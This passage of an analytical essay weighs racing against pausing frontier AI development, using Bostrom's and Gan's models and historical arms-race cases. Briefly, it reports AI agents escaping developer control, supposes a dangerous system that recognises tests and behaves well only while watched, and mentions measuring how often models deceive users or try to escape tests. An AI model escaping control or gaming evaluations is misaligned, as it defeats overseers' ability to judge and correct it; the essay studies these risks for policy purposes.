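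The argument has two weaknesses. First, all the AI risk in the model comes from the launch, but a system that can escape its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did, is dangerous while researchers are still studying it. Second, the leader must be able to pause once its system is finished, and racing may leave it with a rival just behind. Bostrom recognizes this problem, writing that the leading developer has only a few months to use for a pause and that strong competition leaves less room for one.

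### Letting tests set the date

A leader can choose a policy instead of setting a launch date in advance, such as launching after a certain number of successful tests and waiting if they fail. In Bostrom's model, the leader doesn't know whether the risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and at first considers all seven equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with risk x fails with probability x.

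Such tests are good at identifying very risky systems. A system with a 20 percent risk passes four times in five, and one with an 80 percent risk passes once in five. If we ignore the improvements between tests, the safer system is 64 times as likely to pass three in a row. But a system with a 10 percent risk is only about 1.4 times as likely to do so as one with a 20 percent risk. The tests therefore give little help with the decision a leader is most likely to find hard, which is whether to launch a system that looks fairly safe.

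In the scenario with five years to go, a leader that follows the best policy waits 1.2 years on average if the system's true risk was 5 percent, 3.1 years if it was 50, and 5.3 years if it was 95. Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. Bostrom compares leaders with and without tests, who start out equally ignorant:

| Safety progress | Average wait without tests | With tests | Risk at launch without tests | With tests |
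|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists now, 5% a year in the later years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| System exists now, 10% a year in the later years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| System exists in five years, 5% a year in the later years | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |

In the middle row, tests make the launch slightly riskier but bring it forward by two years, because a leader that sees good results no longer has to wait in case the system is one of the worst. The policy does better than any fixed launch date in all three cases, though only by 1 to 4 percent on Bostrom's measure of value. His tests are infrequent and crude, so better ones might achieve more.

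This is the same benefit as option value, and it also depends on the leader being willing to act on what it learns. A company that has already announced a launch date may go ahead even after a failed test. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognize a test and behave well until the test is over. If it can, passing is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

### How a pause can backfire

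Bostrom assumes in his models that someone can choose the date. In practice, a pause needs campaigns, laws and enforcement, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways these could do harm.

Some risks of a pause concern its timing. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If nobody heeds the call for a pause and no disaster follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. A pause also prolongs the time the world must live with existing AI and other dangers without the better AI that might protect against them. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms may improve so much that development leaps ahead when the pause ends.

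Other risks of holding back concern who continues to develop AI. Development could continue in secret or move to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military, where there is less oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Calling AI dangerous enough to stop may also convince governments that they need to have it first.

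The rest are political. Badly written rules could produce paperwork instead of safety. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus that makes the state more authoritarian. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and some campaigners could turn violent. AI companies could unite defensively and push safety researchers aside. Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off going in.

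The list gives no probabilities, so it can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Racing could also produce several of the same harms, including military control of AI and conflict between countries. The list is more useful for comparing kinds of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use up its lead on precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of the political dangers. A worldwide ban with good verification could prevent secret military projects, but it is also the most likely to become permanent, because no country could continue development.

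### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

None of Bostrom's timing models includes a rival developer, and all of them assume that the danger of AI comes from a single launch. In practice, companies build many AI systems, and each might cause a disaster when it is first built or later, while people are using it. Economists who study dangerous technology distinguish transition risk, which comes with each new advance, from state risk, which grows with the time people spend with the technology.

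Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten more advances lie between today's AI and superintelligence, and that each has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total transition risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, whether the advances take one year or five. If living with AI carries another 1 percent risk per year, slowing down from one year to five raises the total risk from 19 percent to 22 percent.

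The case for holding back is stronger if people use the time well. If four extra years of safety research halved the risk of each advance, the slow route would carry a total risk of 14 percent. The case is also stronger if speed is dangerous. Suppose that doubling the pace makes each year four times as risky, perhaps because developers start on the next model before they have understood the last. Spreading the ten advances over five years then cuts their total risk from 18 percent to 4 percent, even with no extra safety research.

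Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study these risks for technology in general. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that running the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged, unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace. They also argue that stagnation isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Growth can bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people more willing to pay for safety because they are richer. The growth rate that minimizes total risk is therefore typically above zero, and they think it may easily be high.

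This is a strong argument against stopping forever but a much weaker one against pacing, because growth can slow to well below its current rate without stopping. 2PM, a business blog, goes too far when it uses the passage to argue that executives who slow down in uncertain times are making a structural mistake. Whether AI developers should slow down depends on how steeply the danger rises with speed, which nobody has measured.

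### Four ways to slow a laboratory

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of pacing proposals in August 2026 that are more specific than most. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
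- A delay before companies may use a new model for AI research, for example nine months.
- A maximum level of risk, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors judging whether a company exceeds it.

The first three options limit what a laboratory does, so inspectors can in principle check compliance, though they may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The last option limits the danger directly, but only if the assessors can estimate that danger.

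Gan studies whether a regulator can promise limits on both danger and delay. Delay is limited because a rival country could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The rival makes no decisions in his model.

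The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, safety research and more capable models. The hazard rises as AI becomes more capable. At full speed, half of it comes from state risk and half from transition risk. Safety research reduces the hazard of every later model by a percentage that the regulator doesn't know when it writes the rule.

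The numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, supplemented by Gan's assumptions, and none of the important ones was measured. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 40 percent if outside assessors enforce a risk limit. Gan treats that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of the hazard of all later models. He uses this as his reference value for the productivity of safety research.

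### Learn first, then develop

Gan limits the combined hazard from three companies to about 4.9 percent a month. Without any safety research, the most advanced model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, and a catastrophe would occur after about 11 days on average. Research has to reduce that hazard by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. At the reference productivity, a laboratory that did nothing but safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving and about 17 months in all.

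The regulator has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay is 12 months. So if safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the reference value, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy and has to accept more danger or more delay.

Gan then looks for a policy that works when productivity is only a little higher. His solution has two stages:

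1. For a year, the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety research and makes no model more capable.
2. It then develops AI at the pace it would have followed without the pause, exactly a year late.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the laboratory starts the second stage with four times as much as it had before the year of research. Development that would have used half of its computing power a year earlier now needs only an eighth. The remaining seven-eighths go to more safety research, without reducing the computing power available for development.

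Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the reference value. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether both could hold under another policy. At 69 percent productivity, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the reference value, the chance under this policy is 2 percent.

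In exchange, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is that low only because AI becomes so valuable afterwards. Gan's model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which a laboratory without customers would have trouble paying for. Governments or investors would have to provide the money.

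If a regulator is confident enough in safety research to rule out anything below the reference value, the laboratory needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research and can then serve customers while it develops. The five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent, though customers still lose about half the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe is again 8 percent.

These results are more robust than the 75 percent they start from. Gan notes that other forecasts are far lower, such as 25 percent from the group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Because he sets the limit on danger in proportion to the full-speed risk, a lower figure changes neither the 57 nor the 69 percent. But the limit's absolute level still matters to a regulator, because the chance of catastrophe would reach 77 percent if the hazard stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months. The 8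 percent depends on the hazard being far below the limit most of the time.

### If safety research achieves little

A regulator that sets a limit on danger doesn't know how long development will take. If safety research is half as productive as in the reference case, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay within Gan's limit falls 25 months behind. If it is a quarter as productive, the laboratory falls 52 months behind. Either delay would give the rival ample time to overtake it. If the regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power, the delay is the same however well safety research goes, but the regulator doesn't know how much danger will remain.

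Rules of that kind can increase the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares that delay the end of the period by 12 months raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with every dangerous model. Making researchers use older models is worse. A lag of 21 months, which Gan set to use up the same year of lead, raises the chance by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

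A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it. Waiting with early models is not very dangerous, and the laboratory resumes with more computing power, so it gets through the dangerous later stages faster. This result deserves suspicion because it holds only if advancing quickly is no more dangerous per step than advancing slowly. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exception applies and danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the rush after the pause could do more harm than the pause did good. Gan acknowledges this, and his policy of repeating the original pace avoids the rush.

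### Where the models agree and differ

| Model | What it favours | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's condition | Waiting until AI risk no longer falls faster than other risks accumulate | Which other risks the leader counts, and how large they are |
| Bostrom's timing model | Usually a wait of months or a few years | The speed of safety research and the death rate |
| Bostrom's model with stages | A short pause once the system exists | How much faster research becomes at that point |
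| Gan | A pause for safety research at the start, then normal speed | The lowest plausible productivity of safety research |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Some growth rather than permanent stagnation | How steeply danger rises with speed |

In all of these models, waiting is justified only if the extra time makes AI safer, either because researchers learn something or because a slower pace is less dangerous in itself. The models also imply that a leader shouldn't normally wait until the risk is zero, because something else will go wrong if it waits long enough.

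Bostrom would wait to pause until the final system exists, but in Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause with extra safety research is at the very start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15. They disagree because Gan assumes that models are dangerous throughout and that lessons from early ones apply fully to later ones. When he assumes instead that research becomes three times as productive by the end, and that half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, the best starting date moves to just after the ninth month. Even then, waiting only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent with an immediate pause to 27 percent. A leader that isn't sure who is right therefore loses little by pausing early, and avoids the risk that it may no longer be able to pause later.

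The two approaches can also be checked against each other. Gan's reference value of 8.3 percent a month is about 64 percent a year. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, progress that fast would justify a wait of about 25 months for someone who puts the risk at 20 percent, and about 17 months for someone who puts it at 10 percent. (This treats a fall in Gan's hazard as an equal fall in Bostrom's launch risk, which is nearly right when the risk is small.) Both waits are longer than the 12-month lead over the rival. If safety research is that productive, even people who are fairly optimistic about AI should want to use the whole lead, and deaths during the delay are no reason to end the wait sooner.

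If safety research is only a tenth as productive, Bostrom's model gives a wait of about six months at a risk of 20 percent and no wait at 10 percent. Bostrom would then launch with the risk still high, because more people would die waiting than safety research could save. Gan's regulator can't keep both promises in that case, and Gan doesn't say which one to break, because his model doesn't assign a value to defeat or to the benefits of AI.

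Evidence about safety research is therefore very valuable to a leader but hard to get. Researchers can count how often a model deceives its users or tries to escape from a test, and see whether a few months of work lower those numbers. They have no such measure for catastrophes that have not happened, so somebody still has to judge how far a fall in bad behaviour today will carry over to a much more capable system.

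## Testing the reasoning on past decisions

Governments have faced choices similar to the one between racing and holding back on AI, when they had to decide whether to build a terrible weapon because an enemy might build it first. Nobody can rerun such a choice to see how a rival would have behaved. But archives on both sides have since opened for some of these decisions, so historians can compare what leaders believed about their rivals with what the rivals were doing.

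### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years, but nearly everyone in Washington was surprised, as the physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Several scientists and politicians, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. The bomb would get its energy from fusing hydrogen and might be 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. Physicists had worked on the theory for seven years and still had no design that worked.

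The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists what to do. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, chaired the committee. Its members opposed the Super even though their report gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They objected because the weapon's power had no upper limit, and anyone who used it would slaughter civilians across hundreds of square miles. Six members wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. The other two who attended, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join the pledge.

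The committee also addressed the fear that Stalin would build the Super anyway. It argued that an American programme wouldn't deter him, and that if he ever used the weapon, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. To strengthen that arsenal, the committee recommended studying how to make more nuclear material, adapting atomic bombs for the battlefield, and testing "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic explosion more efficient. In terms of the break-even condition, the advisers thought D was small, because the Soviet Union might get the weapon first but wouldn't be able to dominate the United States with it.

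The five commissioners split three to two against going ahead. But according to their memorandum to President Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), all five accepted that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as quickly as the Americans, that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 Supers might not let the United States destroy much more territory than additional atomic bombs would.

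They disagreed about how to act on these facts. Gordon Dean, in the minority, thought that renouncing the weapon might give the Soviet Union a monopoly and shake the confidence of America's allies. Henry Smyth, in the majority, remarked that a decision against the Super was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, an argument that economists formalized a quarter of a century later as option value.

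Truman sided with the minority. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructs the decision in The New York Review of Books. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Truman that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, and that American restraint wouldn't stop others from developing it. On January 31, 1950, he met the three officials he had asked for a recommendation. According to an aide to the secretary of state, Truman asked them, "Can the Russians do it?" When they nodded, he said that the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman didn't read the supporting analysis.

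In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

His question was a sensible place to start, but the answer doesn't settle the choice. A rival's ability to build a weapon is a reason to race only if racing would prevent some harm. The committee had argued that it wouldn't, but Truman accepted the Joint Chiefs' assertion that it would.

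### What restraint would probably have cost

In November 1952, the United States exploded its first superbomb, a device called Mike with the force of 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953, with the force of 400,000 tons, and its first true superbomb in November 1955. York uses these dates to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice.

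York assumes that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint, and that their 1953 test would have shocked Washington into a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, it would have produced a device like Mike in April 1956. He thinks it might have finished a few months sooner, because by then the Americans would have had better computers and results from testing boosted bombs.

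| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **York's most probable alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **York's worst plausible alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the most probable alternative, the Soviets are slower than they really were, because no American test has shown them that a much better design exists. In the worst plausible alternative, they keep to their real schedule, and the United States ties with them instead of leading by three years. York argues that a few months either way wouldn't have mattered. Both countries would have needed years after the first test to build many bombs, and the United States had more factories to build them. It also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953, and in 1955 it owned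 more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union.

York also sees a possible gain from restraint. It might have delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He thinks the chance of this preventing the weapon was much less than even, but that the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

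Racing did harm even without a war. The National Security Archive cites a tentative 2001 study that found that fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Some of those tests would have gone ahead without the Super, so only part of that harm is due to Truman's decision.

### Objections to York

York was hardly neutral. According to its publisher, *The Advisors* (York, 1976) draws on his own work on the superbomb project. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes his general view that the United States drove the arms race faster than its own security required. But York had helped build the weapon, so he had at least as much reason to defend the decision as to attack it.

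The weakest part of York's case is the Soviet delay. He thinks Mike spurred the Soviets on and that its fallout may have given them useful clues. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) goes further and claims that American tests gave other countries essential information. Soviet documents suggest otherwise. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, found that Soviet scientists probably reached the superbomb design on their own, while trying to enlarge their 1953 bomb. Even after they had a working design, they weren't sure American bombs used the same principle.

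If the Soviets didn't need Mike, York's most probable alternative becomes his worst plausible one. That alternative still ends in a tie, so his main conclusion holds. Wellerstein and Geist make the tie look a little less comfortable, because American experts had underrated the Soviets' 1953 bomb, which was a practical weapon that an aircraft could drop. By August 1955 the Soviets had a version ready to test with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons.

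The American dates are open to doubt too. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes a 1952 dispute between Teller and Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Bethe thought Teller's discovery of the working design was largely accidental, in which case a programme that began in 1953 might have waited years for the same inspiration. Teller called it a fairly slight modification of ideas scientists had known since 1946. If so, the Americans would have found the design quickly, but the Soviets wouldn't have had much trouble with it either.

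York's conclusion is therefore doubtful mainly if the Soviets were lucky and the Americans unlucky. Suppose the American programme had taken twice as long and finished in early 1959. The Soviet Union would then have led by a little over three years, about as long as the real American lead. The United States didn't turn that lead into dominance, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) points out that it hadn't used its earlier monopoly on the atomic bomb for risky expansion or preventive war either. A Soviet government might have been less restrained, but it would also have faced thousands of American atomic bombs.

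Bundy accepts York's technical argument but disagrees with him about the politics. He argues that no president could have survived the reaction if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then appeared to get it first. This explains Truman's choice well, but it concerns a president's political survival rather than the country's security. If the public would have panicked over a Soviet lead that did little military harm, the danger came partly from how leaders had taught the public to think about such leads.

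Bundy's more interesting complaint is that Truman considered only two options. The United States could have proposed that neither country set off a large thermonuclear explosion. Each side could have detected a violation from outside the other's borders, and nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it. Scientists could have continued their theoretical work, so the United States would have been ready if the Soviets cheated. Fermi and Rabi had suggested the core of this idea. Dean and his fellow commissioner Lewis Strauss, who both favoured building the weapon, also wanted to approach Moscow first. Four advisers from opposite sides of the debate thus supported a conditional policy, but nobody worked it into a plan for the president. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer revived the idea and urged the government to postpone the first test, but the government went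 ahead.

Gorelik quotes Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist who designed hydrogen bombs before he became a dissident. Sakharov wrote that Stalin's government would have seen any American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it at once. He also knew that the Soviet crash programme had begun in June 1948, before the American debate. Gorelik's essay is an opinion piece that takes Teller's side, but Sakharov's testimony is hard to dismiss. *Research note*, an article in *International Security*, supports York's analysis overall, but it also reports that Soviet writers don't name Truman's decision as a stimulus for their own programme, which is consistent with Sakharov's account.

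This is strong evidence against the hope that the United States could have stopped the Soviets by setting an example. It does little to weaken York's argument, which assumes that the Soviets would have carried on regardless. It is also weaker evidence against a test ban, because Washington would have found out if Stalin had broken one. Stalin might still have refused a ban, but Truman could then have gone ahead after a delay of perhaps a few months.

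If York is right, Truman made the mistake of racing when the United States could have held back at an acceptable risk. His decision is useful for testing beliefs about the rival and the value of a lead, but not beliefs about loss of control, because a hydrogen bomb doesn't escape from the people who build it.

### Rivals that were weaker than they looked

The atomic bomb project began with a mistaken belief about a rival. President Roosevelt made the bomb a top priority in 1941 because he feared that Hitler was building one, a fear that Bundy calls false. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested the weapon in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

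Starting the Manhattan Project was defensible, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. But the case shows how hard it is to stop once the reason for racing has gone. By 1945 the project had acquired other purposes, including ending the war with Japan, and nobody in charge took the news from Germany as a reason to reconsider. That summer a group of physicists in Chicago warned that the United States couldn't keep its discoveries secret and that a nuclear arms race would follow. Someone who supports racing today, expecting the leader to pause later, should ask who will make that decision and when.

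In the late 1950s Americans made a similar error about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, the agencies had used satellite photographs to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that America was ahead.

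The United States went on to deploy about 1,000 long-range missiles of a single type, the Minuteman. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and passed the American total around 1970. The United States had raced needlessly against a rival that was barely competing, and this probably helped to create the rival that Americans had feared. Khrushchev was partly to blame because he boasted about missiles he didn't have. A country that is behind has a motive to look strong, so its claims about its progress are poor evidence of where it stands.

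### When a rival exploited restraint

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest example for people who distrust restraint. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed an international treaty banning such weapons. It then greatly expanded its secret programme, much of it inside an organization that claimed to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty provided for no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

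The Soviets also seem to have doubted that the Americans had really stopped. Sakharov said Stalin would have reacted the same way to a halt in American work on the hydrogen bomb. The other side may not even believe a promise that nobody can check.

Yet it is hard to identify anything the United States lost. Nixon's advisers had reasoned, much as Oppenheimer's committee had, that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need biological ones, and the secret Soviet arsenal never gave Moscow a durable advantage. It did harm the Soviet Union itself in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. So the rival exploited American restraint, but restraint may still have been the better choice. People who use this case to argue against slowing down AI have to show that a cheating rival would gain something that the leader's remaining strength couldn't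 offset. That may well be true of superintelligence, which would give a rival a much greater advantage than a stock of anthrax.

The programme stayed hidden because a germ weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory. Nuclear explosions are far easier to detect, and the record of restraint on nuclear testing is better. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organization CNA, includes the moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 among its cases. The Soviet Union said in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. All three hurried through many tests before the moratorium began seven months later. It held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and, within two months, set off the largest bomb in history. In 1963 the same three countries agreed to a lasting ban on tests in the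 atmosphere.

Whether the moratorium counts as a success depends on the date at which one judges it. It also shows that a pause can fail without secret cheating. Both sides rushed before the pause began, and one was ready to move fast when it ended.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies face commercial pressure that governments mostly don't. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example of scientific restraint is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had voluntarily suspended some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on safety rules for resuming them. It cites the Boeing 737 Max as the commercial example. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died in the crashes that followed.

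Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position, since each wants to dominate the market before selling shares to the public. Even so, both gave up some time in 2026.

Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks, which is an example of pacing, since the company could have started sooner. OpenAI's failed training runs and forced pauses are better evidence of the harm from haste than of the harm from restraint. Neither company stopped all its work. Researchers can prepare for a training run while it is delayed, so a six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks.

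It is hard to tell whether rivals gained. If Chinese companies had kept up their full pace while every American laboratory stood still for six weeks, a lead of seven months would have shrunk to about five and a half. But the measured lead normally varies by much more than that, so the change would not be noticeable. Comparing the two companies with each other doesn't help much either. Both lost time in the same year, so neither case shows what happens to a laboratory that slows down while its closest competitor carries on.

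The pauses show that a leading company can put off important work for more than a month without collapsing, which weakens those arguments for racing that imply every day is decisive. But they are weak evidence about a year-long pause, which would give customers time to leave and rivals time to train a whole new generation of models. A company might also pause for reasons other than safety, such as a chip shortage or a wish to avoid another scandal before a share sale. Historians will need internal documents to tell these motives apart, as they did with the hydrogen bomb.

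### What past cases can tell a leader

Leaders have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. Americans overestimated Germany's bomb project and the Soviet missile force, but the Soviet atomic bomb surprised most of them, and their experts later underrated the Soviet bomb of 1953. Hindsight hasn't always corrected such errors. For decades people said that the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb less than a year after the Americans. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) objects that the Soviets needed three years to test a comparable design.

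A leader therefore can't correct its estimates by assuming that rivals are always weaker than they seem, but it can identify where the bad estimates came from. In 1949 officials ignored their own scientists' correct forecast, and before 1961 they let fear guide their missile estimates where evidence was missing. Satellite photographs did more to correct those estimates than years of argument had.

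We can't use such cases to estimate how often rivals exploit restraint. Leaders have seldom tried restraint, and the hydrogen bomb decision isn't an example because Truman didn't try it. Any count would also be biased, since successful cheating may stay hidden for years. In 1980 a historian might have listed the biological weapons treaty as a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

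Past cases are an even poorer guide to the chance of a catastrophe without precedent. The world got through the nuclear arms race without a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence that the race was safe. If, for example, the race had carried a one in three chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a two in three chance of the peaceful outcome we saw. A catastrophe that killed everyone could also never appear in anyone's historical record, however likely it had been.

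Choosing cases is also a problem, because an advocate of racing can cite only the Soviet germ laboratories and an advocate of restraint only the missile gap. CNA deliberately studied both failed and successful attempts at cooperation between Washington and Moscow, including a 1955 proposal for each country to let the other fly over its territory, which the Soviets rejected within two weeks. Anyone drawing lessons for AI from history should likewise choose cases by the situation the leader faced, such as a short lead, an uncertain danger and a rival it couldn't see clearly, before looking up how each one ended.
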